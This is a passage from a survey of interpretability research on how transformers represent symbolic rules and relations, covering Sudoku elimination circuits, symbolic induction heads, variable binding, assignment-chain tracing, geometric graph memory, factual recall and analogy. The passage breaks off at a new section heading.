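Fixed meanings affect how the network finds the relevant information. In the algebra network, the elimination heads must search the context for facts that share a symbol with the query. The Sudoku network can permanently learn which tokens belong to columns 4 to 6, so a head can specialize in them.

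The Sudoku strategy will usually pass the renaming test for digits, because swapping 1 and 2 throughout a puzzle swaps them in its solution, and the network solves almost every puzzle. Swapping the names of two arbitrary cells is different, because a cell's position determines which other cells constrain it. The network's elimination rule is therefore relational with respect to digits but depends on fixed knowledge of the grid.

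### A symbolic rule stored as directions

The rule "remove every digit already present in the cell's row, column or box" is short and symbolic. The network represents the rule's terms, such as "7 is present in column 5", as linear directions in the residual stream and combines them by adding vectors. It can therefore be described accurately in both symbolic terms, which give the rule that determines the candidates, and geometric terms, which explain how the network stores and combines the information the rule needs.

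The output directions in the Sudoku network reflect which constraints two placements share. Placements of the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, which rises to 0.37 if they also share a box. Unrelated placements are nearly at right angles. The values vary little within each of these categories, so the network does not appear to place 7 closer to 8 than to 1. This differs from adding angles on a clock, where a number's position on the circle encodes its value. Sudoku uses digits only as labels, so solving it does not require representing their numerical order.

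### The solver's influence

The training traces came from a solver that fills all available naked singles before trying anything else. Predicting its next move therefore requires finding cells with exactly one candidate, which the 91 neurons do. The traces do not include candidates or the solver's reasons for choosing a cell, so the network had to infer the naked-single rule from the placements, but their order showed when to use it. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test whether the same circuit appears after training on traces without backtracking.

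Results on smaller puzzles suggest that such demonstrations help a lot. Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, trained small networks on 4-by-4 Sudoku, where repeatedly filling naked singles solves every puzzle that has a unique solution. Their main networks used spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. One network learned to fill all the naked singles on the current board, and an external loop fed the updated board back to it. It solved 98.7% of puzzles whose completed grids had not appeared in training. When trained on complete solutions instead, the network solved only 69% with the same loop. Networks that produced the whole solution at once mostly recalled grids from training. They also found the same ranking in networks without spiking neurons. These results show that training on the rule's steps helps a network solve new puzzles. Gao and Huang did not look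 for an elimination circuit, so the results do not show which internal mechanism the network learns.

Todd and colleagues' training sequences contain no comparable demonstration, because the facts are drawn at random and their order does not depend on which answers elimination could determine. The algebra network is therefore better evidence that a network can learn elimination without imitating a solver, although the Sudoku experiments tested the individual parts of the circuit more directly.

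## Recognizing patterns of roles regardless of the symbols that fill them

The copying and elimination heads in Todd and colleagues' algebra network start from a symbol in the query and look for the same symbol in earlier facts. This fails when the query contains only symbols that have not appeared before. Suppose a language model reads these three lines, made of randomly chosen word fragments, and has to complete the last one:

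iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe

In the first two lines, the third token repeats the first (ABA), so the answer is ks. If the third token had repeated the second (ABB), the answer would have been ixe. Marcus used such patterns in 1999 to study how seven-month-old infants learn rules.

An ordinary induction head has nothing to match, because neither ks nor ixe occurs in the first two lines. The model can copy the answer from the query's two tokens, but always choosing the same position would be right only half the time if both rules are equally common. The model has to infer the pattern from the earlier lines, regardless of which tokens fill it.

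Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave this task to Llama 3.1 70B. After two examples, the model solved 95% of the problems.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, in the early, middle and late layers.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* act at the third token of each complete example. In "iac ilege iac", they attend from the second iac to the first. They mainly copy where the matching token stands in its line, and carry little information about which token it is. This marks the third token as having role A. In an ABB example, they attend to the second token and mark the third as B.
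2. *Symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the query. They attend to the third tokens of the examples and copy their roles, which gives the prediction that the missing token has role A.
3. *Retrieval heads* also act at the end of the query. They attend to the query token that has the predicted role, here ks, and raise its logit.

In these patterns, A always comes first and B second, so "the token in role A" and "the first token in the line" refer to the same token. The rule is relational under either description.

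### Separating roles from tokens

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts that had either the same answer but different rules or the same rule but different answers. The original prompt in both kinds of pair is the one above, whose answer is ks.

| Prompt that supplies the patch | Its answer | Result if the heads carry a role | Result if they carry a token |
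|---|---|---|---|
| ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks, in role B | ixe | ks |
| iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ixe, in role A | ks | ixe |

Neither prompt in the first pair would produce the required answer on its own, which is also true of the pairs Todd and colleagues used for the closure set.

Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far the patch moved the logits towards the expected answer. For example, if the expected answer is ixe and the patch moves its logit from 4 below that of ks to 1 above it, the score is 5. They found the abstraction heads by patching the first kind of pair at the third tokens of the examples, and the symbolic induction heads by patching it at the end of the query. They found the retrieval heads using the second kind of pair. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had significant scores.

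Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all heads in the model to get the same effect. The model therefore needs the highest-scoring heads for the task, but the comparison doesn't show whether it needs them only for tasks of this kind.

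The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads represent roles but also retain some information about the tokens. A linear classifier could read the role from these outputs with over 98% accuracy, even though its training and test prompts had no tokens in common. However, the outputs were somewhat more similar when two prompts shared a token. Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them.

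These results also bear on Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary induction heads might copy abstract patterns as well as literal ones. Across all heads in Llama 3.1 70B, scores for ordinary and symbolic induction correlated at only 0.11, so different heads perform the two functions, at least for this task.

### Other models and other patterns

Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few or no abstraction heads.

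Llama 3.1 70B also showed the three stages on two kinds of analogy. In the first, the model is given "[i j k] [i j l]" and must complete "[w x y]" with "[w x z]". In the second, it is given pairs of synonyms or antonyms and must complete another pair. The stages came in the same order, but the heads sometimes differed. Symbolic induction heads that scored high on synonyms tended to score low on antonyms, with a correlation of −0.63. The model therefore seems to use a similar sequence of steps for these tasks, but not a single set of heads for every abstract rule.

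The letter analogies also require more than retrieval, because after finding y, the model must replace it with z. The evidence suggests that MLP layers after the retrieval heads do this. This step depends on the order of the alphabet, so unlike the ABA task, it would fail if we renamed the letters.

### How examples strengthen the circuit

A model usually gets better at the ABA task as it sees more examples. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied whether this happens because new heads become involved or the same heads have a larger effect. One of the models, Gemma 2 2B, solved 17% of ABA problems after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The highest-scoring heads were mostly the same throughout. On ABB problems, the leading symbolic induction head had about eight times as much effect after ten examples as after one.

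Wessel then took the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. Gemma's accuracy on ABA problems changed as follows:

| Patched heads | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17% |
| All available groups | 56% | 88% |
| Retrieval heads only | 18% | 67% |
| Symbolic induction heads only | 31% | 71% |
| Symbolic induction heads only, from a prompt with different tokens | 23% | 54% |
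| Random other heads | 1% | 9% |

The large gains in the second row are hard to interpret because the two prompts shared their query tokens, so the retrieval heads could carry over the finished answer. The second-to-last row avoids this problem because the source prompt doesn't contain the correct token, so the patch can only supply the rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, patches of this kind worked about equally well with shared and different tokens. They worked less well with different tokens in Gemma and Qwen 3 4B, so the signal in those two models seems partly tied to particular tokens.

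Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so any circuit the model uses must already exist. Wessel's more informative result is that the leading heads stay largely the same as their effect grows with more examples. In Qwen, however, the score of the leading symbolic induction head rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten, apparently because the work spread over more heads.

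In another experiment, Wessel combined the average outputs of Gemma's significant heads into a *function vector*, a vector that represents a task. Yang and colleagues had found that the heads that produce function vectors largely overlap with the symbolic induction heads. Adding the vector to ABA prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was still 65% with the symbolic induction heads disabled, but only 13% with the retrieval heads disabled. The vector can therefore partly replace the induction stage, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result, and at its original length it raised accuracy only to 2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the later heads can respond to than of how they normally receive the rule.

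### A different circuit in small transformers

Much smaller networks can also learn abstract patterns. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model learned abstract templates and used them to continue sequences correctly. Li and Webb looked inside a 12-layer transformer they had trained only on the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of another, such as "k d k m p", where the answer is m.

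Three heads in an early layer acted as symbol abstraction heads. From the third token of the example, they attended to the earlier token that matched it. Their outputs were similar whenever two prompts had the same rule, even if the tokens differed. Patching their outputs between prompts with different rules but the same third token moved the answer in the expected direction.

The network Li and Webb studied brings both query tokens to the final position and stores them in separate directions of the residual stream, one set for each role. Later layers seem to rotate these directions, depending on the rule, until the right token is in the directions the output layer reads. Li and Webb did not find symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in this network.

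A simplified version has two slots, which contain the vectors of m and p, and an output layer that reads only the second slot. Under ABB, p is already in the second slot, so nothing needs to change. Under ABA, a quarter turn changes (m, p) into (−p, m), which puts m in the second slot.

Li and Webb used linear probes to locate this change. They gave every query the same two tokens, in either order, and trained a probe on ABA problems to predict whether a particular one of them was the correct answer. Under ABA, the token's role always agrees with whether it is the answer, so the probe could rely on either. The two conflict under ABB, so testing the probe on ABB problems shows which one it relies on. They also trained probes on ABB and tested them on ABA. Averaged over both directions, the probes' predictions matched the role perfectly in layers 0 to 4 and the answer perfectly from layer 7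 onward, with the change taking place in layers 5 and 6.

The probes locate the change but do not show that it is a rotation. Heads that copied only the chosen token into the output directions could produce the same results. The evidence for a rotation is that the activations follow an arc from layer to layer when plotted along their main directions of variation. Reversing the proposed rotation partway through the network would be a stronger test, since the network should then answer with the other query token.

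### Whether a rotation counts as symbolic

The clock algorithm for modular addition also rotates vectors, but by an angle that depends on the number. Li and Webb propose that the rule alone determines whether the network rotates the slots. The same rotation works for any two tokens, and if we rename m, it selects m under its new name. Although the network carries out this strategy with a geometric operation, the strategy is symbolic, because we can write it as a short rule over variables: if the example's third token matches its first, answer with the query's first token, and otherwise answer with the query's second.

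The rule also predicts that the network's error rate should be the same for all tokens. If certain pairs of tokens interfered with each other during the rotation, the rule would describe the network only approximately, and we would need the geometry to explain the errors.

### Binding values to names

A network that predicts role A must also represent which token currently has that role. Keeping track of such connections is called *variable binding*. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies it in LLaMA 30B with prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob's city, the model must connect Bob with Thailand, not France.

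Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model labels each pair with a *binding identifier*. It adds one vector to the activation of the name and a corresponding vector to the activation of the country. For pair number k, the two activations are

name: f(name) + b(k)
country: g(country) + c(k)

where f and g represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the identifier. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier corresponds to Bob's.

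To test this, they estimated the difference between the identifiers of the first and second pairs by averaging over many prompts. They then used it to exchange the identifiers of the two countries, without changing the countries themselves. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct for the original text:

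| Exchanged identifiers | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the second exchange undid the effect of the first. If the exchanges had merely damaged the activations, making both should have done at least as much harm as making one. Using random vectors in place of the identifiers had almost no effect.

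Addition is enough here, without the multiplication in Smolensky's tensor products, because each token in a transformer has its own residual stream, which keeps the sums for France and Thailand separate.

The identifiers are arbitrary labels that contain no information about Alice or France, but their geometry affects how well they work. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of identifiers can also serve as identifiers, and that the model has more trouble distinguishing those that are close together. This difficulty may help explain a later result in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which tested nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval based on a pair's position worked well at the beginning and end of the context but became unreliable in the middle, where the models also relied on two other mechanisms with sharper signals. Feng and Steinhardt had also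 found a question-answering task in which a model connected the words directly, without identifiers.

### Following a chain of assignments

In a computer program, the value of a variable may be another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. The network had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore the rest. A shorter example is:

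k=3
m=k
b=8
q=b
z=q
\#z:

The last line is a query for the value of z. Since z equals q, q equals b, and b equals 8, the answer is 8. The first two lines are distractors.

Wu and colleagues traced the path of the number through the network by patching in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run with a different number in place of the 8. In the example, the value would move as follows:

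1. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 bring it from the 8 in "b=8" to the b in "q=b".
2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 bring it from there to the q in "z=q", and then to the z in the query.
3. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 bring it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

A person would probably start at z and work backwards, but the network passes the value forwards because each position can only read from earlier ones. Each step needs a later layer than the one before, which limits how long a chain the network can follow this way.

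In the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer must be a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then began to choose the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. In the example above, it would give 3 instead of 8. Later, the network learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

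The trained network still uses the shortcut. When a chain of two or more assignments begins on the first line, the network usually sends the number straight to the final colon in an early layer. When the answer is elsewhere, the slower method overrides this guess. Wu and colleagues found this by patching programs with the answer on different lines. Accuracy and the renaming test would not reveal the shortcut, because a rule that always picks the number on the first line works the same way whatever the variables are called.

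### Looking up variables and adding their values

Some problems require both a variable lookup and arithmetic. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, 19+a=", with addition modulo 59. The answer is 2, because 19 + 42 = 61, which is 2 more than 59.

The model uses attention to look up a variable's value. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the position of 42 also stores a. The final "=" attends to the two terms of the sum and copies them. In the second layer, the "=" uses its copy of a to find the position that also stores a, and retrieves 42 from it. This is a modified induction head whose output goes into a further calculation instead of directly becoming the answer.

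The MLP layer that follows does the addition. Its neurons respond to sums of cosine waves, much like neurons in networks trained only on modular addition. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed the lookup and gave this MLP the vectors of two numbers, it produced the correct sum for 99.94% of all pairs.

The renaming test would give different results for the two parts. Swapping the names of two variables throughout a problem does not affect the lookup, but swapping the numerals 3 and 4 makes the sums wrong. The lookup is relational, while the addition is geometric. They work together because the lookup replaces each variable with the vector of its number, so the MLP receives nearly the same input for "b+c=" when b is 3 and c is 4 as it does for "3+4=".

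This division lets the network solve combinations it has not seen. In training, some variables never appeared as the first term of a sum, and others never appeared as the second. When Exoo and colleagues tested variables in the positions they had never occupied, the network was 99.6% accurate. It was 99.4% accurate on pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training, either directly or through variables. The network had learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables, so the lookup could use the existing addition circuit. Exoo and colleagues analyzed only one trained network in detail, but they expect others to work the same way.

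### What a transformer can implement and what it learns

Smolensky and colleagues started with the rules and built a network to carry them out, whereas all the studies above start with a trained network and try to find the rule it follows. The network's task is to apply a template from a single example. If the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network must turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The task also includes templates made of random symbols, so knowledge of English is not enough to solve it.

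Smolensky and colleagues wrote the solution as a list of *productions*, each of which has a condition and an action. If certain variables have certain values, the production writes new values into other variables. A compiler translates this list into a simplified, symbolic form of attention, and then into the weights of a transformer that has attention layers but no MLP layers. They also proved that networks of this type are *Turing universal*, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory.

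The construction shows what such a network can implement, but it does not show what training produces. The compiled network must also identify where a phrase begins and ends, because the four-word phrase "a small black cat" has to move as a unit. The circuits in the ABA experiments do not need to do this, since each role there belongs to a single token.

Smolensky and colleagues offer their construction as a source of hypotheses about trained models, and this requirement suggests a test. Researchers could look for activations that record where a phrase ends and patch them between prompts whose phrases differ in length. If a trained model uses such a record, the patch should make it copy too few or too many words while still putting the phrases in the right order.

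## Relational problems that networks solve with geometry

A network can learn a geometric strategy even when a problem consists entirely of relations between arbitrary symbols. The clearest cases are graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. If the nodes have random names, the only thing to learn is which nodes are linked. Networks often store such data by giving each node a meaningful position.

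### Two ways to store a graph

We can see seven nodes in a row, c–b–a–r–d–e–f, as a root, r, with two arms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a network can memorize the six edges.

*Associative memory* gives each node an arbitrary vector and keeps the edges in a separate matrix. If Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the score for going from u to v is

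Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ over all edges (x, y).

When the embeddings have length one and are at right angles to each other, this score is 1 for every edge and 0 for every other pair. In its simplest form, *geometric memory* uses the dot product Φ(u) · Φ(v) as the score, without such a matrix, so the embeddings have to reflect the graph.

One useful coordinate for the row of seven has the values 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 and −0.71, from c to f. The table compares the two kinds of memory for the end node c:

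| Pair | Steps apart | Associative score | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and b | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| c and a | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c and d | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

No edge links c to a or d, but the coordinate still shows that a is on the same arm as c and that d is not. The coordinates of a and r have a product of 0 even though the two are neighbours, so a network needs more coordinates to store every edge.

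The values of a node's neighbours always add up to 1.41 times the node's own value. For b, the sum is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. This makes the coordinate an *eigenvector* of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere, and 1.41 is its eigenvalue. The fourth power of this matrix counts the four-step walks between each pair of nodes, and its eigenvalues are the fourth powers of the original ones. An eigenvalue of 1.41 becomes 4, while one of 0.77 becomes 0.34. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe how nodes are connected over many steps. A network that relies mainly on these eigenvectors has combined separate facts about neighbours into information about distant nodes.

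### Finding the first step of a path

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this on *path-star graphs*, which have a root with many arms of equal length. Given a leaf, the last node of an arm, the network must write out the path from the root to that leaf. The first node is the hard part, because each later node follows from the one before. Earlier researchers had designed the task so that networks trained to predict the next token would fail, and they do fail when the prompt lists the edges, even on tiny graphs.

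Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained networks to memorize the edges of one fixed graph in their weights. In the strictest version, the networks also learned the first node on the path for 75% of the leaves. The remaining arms appeared in training only as separate edges. On these arms, the networks named the first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and on paths of 6 to 10 steps. Both transformers and Mamba, an architecture without attention, succeeded.

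Associative memory makes this hard to explain. The network would have to look up the node before the leaf, then the node before that, up to ten times. It would have to learn this chain of lookups from examples that give only the final result, and an almost correct chain scores no better than a wrong one. With geometric memory, the task takes a single step. If all the nodes on an arm have similar vectors, the network can choose the root's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the leaf's. In the row of seven, given the leaf c, the network would choose a, whose product with c is 0.50, over d, whose product with c is −0.50.

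In the trained embeddings, a leaf was more similar to the first node of its own arm than to those of other arms, even in networks that had trained only on edges. These networks could later learn the first-node task on some arms and apply it to the rest. Networks with embeddings frozen at random values failed the task, which is stronger evidence for the role of geometry than the similarities alone. A more direct test would be to shift a leaf's vector towards another arm. The network should then name the first node of that arm.

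### Why compression does not explain the geometry

Geometry is less surprising in modular addition, where sines and cosines replace a long table with a short formula. The edges of a graph with random names offer no such saving, because none of them can be inferred from the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the geometry and rejected all of them:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
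|---|---|
| Training rewards knowledge of distant nodes. | The geometry also forms when networks train only on single edges. |
| The network has no room for a lookup table. | On small graphs, the same networks can store the edges associatively if their embeddings are frozen. |
| A lookup table is harder to learn. | On a tiny path-star graph, associative memory forms in 2 training steps and geometric memory in about 100. |
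| Geometry is a more compact way to store the graph. | For path-star graphs and cycles, associative memory is at most twice as complex, measured in bits or by the size of the weights. |

A factor of two might still favour geometry slightly, but even this difference disappears when a network has separate input and output embeddings.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also studied a much simpler network, a single embedding table used for both input and output. After training on edges, its embeddings aligned with a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, even though they had 100 dimensions for far fewer nodes. Ordinary training can therefore favour these directions even when dimensions are not scarce. However, this network cannot store the usual kind of associative memory, so it cannot show why a transformer would learn the geometric kind instead. The transformers' geometry was also less orderly, and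 the researchers conjecture that transformers mix both kinds of memory.

### Memorization without visible geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that a network can memorize a graph without any recognizable geometry. They trained eight-layer transformers on 60-node graphs to name a successor of any given node, and every network reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They then measured the rank correlation between the distance separating two nodes' vectors and the number of steps separating the nodes in the graph. A value of 1 means both distances put all pairs in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

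| Graph | Rank correlation | Renamings that leave the graph unchanged | Uncertainty about the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one direction | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle, one direction | 0.04 | 60 | 0 |
| Random graph, three neighbours per node | 0.33 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Ring, four nearest neighbours per node | 0.56 | 120 | 1.39 |
| The same ring with a fifth of its edges rewired at random | 0.63 | 1 | 1.37 |

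(The uncertainty is the entropy of the successor, which is 0 when there is only one and 1.39 when there are four equally likely ones.)

Reddy and colleagues conclude that stable geometry appears only when the graph and the training objective together limit how interchangeable the nodes are. If many arrangements of the nodes fit the data equally well, training does not favor the one that matches the graph's distances. But formal symmetry (third column) predicts the correlations poorly. The chain has no symmetry and no visible geometry, while the unrewired ring has 120 symmetries and a correlation of 0.56. Reddy and colleagues therefore also count nodes as interchangeable when the task treats them alike. They measure this by the uncertainty in the last column, which fits the results better than formal symmetry does.

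Shared successors may be a simpler explanation. In the ring with four neighbours per node, adjacent nodes share two of their four successors, so giving them similar vectors helps to predict both sets. In a one-way cycle, no two nodes share a successor, so similar vectors bring no such benefit. The eigenvector account leads to the same conclusion, because the successor table of a one-way cycle only permutes the nodes. It therefore stretches every direction equally, and training has no leading directions to favour.

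Noroozizadeh and colleagues had trained their networks on edges in both directions. When Reddy and colleagues did the same for the cycle, the correlation rose only to 0.15. The network may have a geometry that the measurement misses. On a two-way cycle, adjacent nodes share no successors, but nodes two steps apart share one. Training may therefore put every second node close together and push neighbours apart.

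Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed such *zigzag* arrangements in some networks and traced them to eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. For the row of seven, the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue has the values 0.38, −0.71, 0.92, −1, 0.92, −0.71 and 0.38, so neighbours always have opposite signs. Such directions are useful because a vector's dot product with itself is large, and without them every node would predict itself as its own successor. When they added an edge from each node to itself, making that prediction correct, the zigzag usually disappeared.

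A zigzag stores the graph in the positions of its nodes, but its plot looks disorderly, and distances between vectors do not match distances in the graph. Reddy and colleagues limit their conclusions to the distance measures they used. Comparing the vectors directly with the cycle's eigenvectors would show whether the two-way cycle lacks a geometry.

### Storing facts in a subject's vector

Facts about people or places usually involve several relations. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider N subjects, each with one attribute for each of R relations. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all these facts with embeddings whose size grows only in proportion to R log N.

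In their construction, a subject's embedding contains a code for each of its attributes. If k was born in p and works as an m, the embedding of k is the code for p followed by the code for m. The MLP selects the block for the relation in the query. The embeddings store the facts, and the MLP performs the same selection for every subject.

To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues gave networks random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, learned embeddings needed 128 dimensions for perfect recall, while embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. Two experiments then tested the mechanism:

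- They changed the part of a subject's representation that encoded one attribute. The network's answer for that relation changed accordingly, while its answers for the other relations remained mostly stable.
- They drew a completely new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them, without retraining the MLP. It answered a substantial share of the new queries correctly, which an MLP that had memorized individual facts could not do.

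The network therefore combines a geometric memory with something close to a symbolic rule: "return the attribute stored under the queried relation". The second experiment is like a renaming test for the MLP alone, because the rule still works when every subject has new attributes.

The network's mistakes are also evidence of how it stores facts. When the embeddings were too small (24 to 48 dimensions), 78–84% of the network's errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. Random errors would fit this pattern 0.37% of the time. At an accuracy of about 57%, such confusions made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. When an embedding is too small, its blocks overlap and the selector picks up the wrong one. A lookup table would be less likely to fail this way.

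Some chains of facts are hard to follow even with a good geometry. A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of k?" combines two relations. With eight relations, there are 8³ = 512 possible three-step questions about each subject. If the facts are random, a network that answers in one pass must either store all these answers in the subject's embedding or have an MLP wide enough to look up each step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-pass network can't avoid some requirement of this kind, but that writing down the intermediate answers removes it. The path-star task is easier because all the nodes on an arm lead back to the same first node.

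The evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational. Linear probes recovered the first token of the correct attribute for 53–55% of facts in a Wikipedia-based dataset, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

### Analogies as vector addition

Networks can also solve analogies geometrically, even though analogies seem to require comparing relations. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two separate sets of entities with the same internal structure. If k has relation r₁ to d in one set, then k's counterpart m has the same relation to d's counterpart p in the other. The training data include these facts and statements such as "k f m", where the token f means "corresponds to". The network must complete "d f" with p, although this correspondence never appeared in training.

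Minegishi and colleagues propose that the network aligns the two sets in space and adds the vector f to d, so that p ≈ d + f. Attention brings d to the position of f, and the residual stream adds the two vectors. A symbolic strategy would instead compare d's relations with those of every candidate in the other set.

They measured the alignment with *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between linked entities:

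E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. During training, the energy fell substantially before the network began to solve analogies. The attention from f to the source entity also rose beforehand.

Low energy is an imperfect sign of alignment. Suppose k and d lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their counterparts m and p at (0, 3) and (1, 3). Adding f = (0, 3) gives the right answer for both, but the squared distance between counterparts is 9. Shrinking the arrangement to a tenth of its size reduces this to 0.09 without improving the alignment. Minegishi and colleagues' other measure, parallelism, is more direct. It is the cosine between f and the difference between the target's output vector and the source's embedding, and it rose together with performance.

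Some training conditions affected both geometry and performance. With 1,000 relations in the data, the network learned to solve analogies but later lost the ability, and the energy rose again as performance fell. These results link the two but don't show that the alignment produces the answers. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and call for activation patching. One test would be to add p − m to the embedding of k. If the two sets are aligned, this difference equals d − k, so the network should answer "k f" with p instead of m. A network that had stored each correspondence separately would not be expected to respond this way.

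*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some alignment. It proves that, in a simplified transformer, joint training gives two entities with a shared property almost parallel representations. An attribute learned for one then transfers to the other. The model includes attention but simplifies the rest of the network, so the proof shows how alignment can support an analogy, but not that large models solve analogies this way.

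Minegishi and colleagues also tested the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a short prompt. It states that entity 1 has relation a to 2 and relation b to 3, that 6 has relation a to 4 and relation b to 7, and that 1 corresponds to 6. The counterpart of 3 is 7, and Gemma 2 2B gave this answer a probability of 0.74. In both models, the energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the right answer rose. But the problem can also be solved by simple matching, because 3 follows relation b in the prompt and the only other entity that follows b is 7. An attention head could find 7 this way without any alignment, so the falling energy might result from the match rather than cause it.

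### The dispute over maps formed in context

Researchers still dispute a similar question about the word grid that Park and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Park's group concluded that the reorganized representations allow the model to continue the random walk. *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (2024) had also reported such grids and rings.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) reproduces the grid but offers a simpler explanation for the model's accuracy. An induction head can copy the word that followed the current one earlier in the walk, and that word is always a valid answer because every step leads to a neighbour.

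To test this explanation, the study ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads, then set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero. Disabling 32 heads of either type greatly reduced accuracy, while disabling 32 other heads at random did little harm. The grid remained visible without the induction heads but lost its shape without the previous-token heads.

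The result for the induction heads counts most against Park and colleagues' interpretation, because it shows that the grid alone is not enough for good performance. The result for the previous-token heads is ambiguous, because they supply information that the induction heads need, so the model should get worse without them whether or not it uses the grid.

Previous-token heads could create the grid as a by-product. In a random walk, the preceding word that they copy is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours' vectors. We can calculate the effect for seven words in a ring whose vectors start at right angles to each other and have length one. If we add half of each neighbour's vector to every word, the cosine similarities become:

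| Steps apart on the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing also scales the directions that describe the ring as a whole by 1.62, and the others by 0.78 and 0.10. A plot of the two directions with the most variation shows a clean ring, although no component has computed a position. The critics found the same effect in a simulation that started from random vectors for the 16 words of the grid. In Llama, individual activations also tended to lie between the average vectors for the current and preceding words, as expected from mixing.

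This explanation has gaps. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of a sequence, but the grid becomes clear only after many words, and the critics acknowledge that simple mixing does not explain the delay. Accuracy also kept rising with context after they disabled the top induction heads, so either weaker induction heads took over or the model has another method. Park and colleagues had argued that copying known neighbours would produce a different learning curve, but their argument assumes perfect copying, and real attention heads may copy less reliably.

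Experiments with other tasks are also inconclusive. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* introduced adaptive world modeling, a task that requires models to apply a structure defined in the prompt. Open models struggled even when their activations encoded the structure, and the leading closed reasoning models of early 2026 did not perform the task reliably. This suggests many of these maps have little effect on behaviour.

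David and Fomin's patching results for Gemma-31B suggest the opposite. However, replacing the whole activation also changes which item it represents. The model could then find the new item's successor by applying the rule in its prompt, without using any distances.

### Testing whether positions matter

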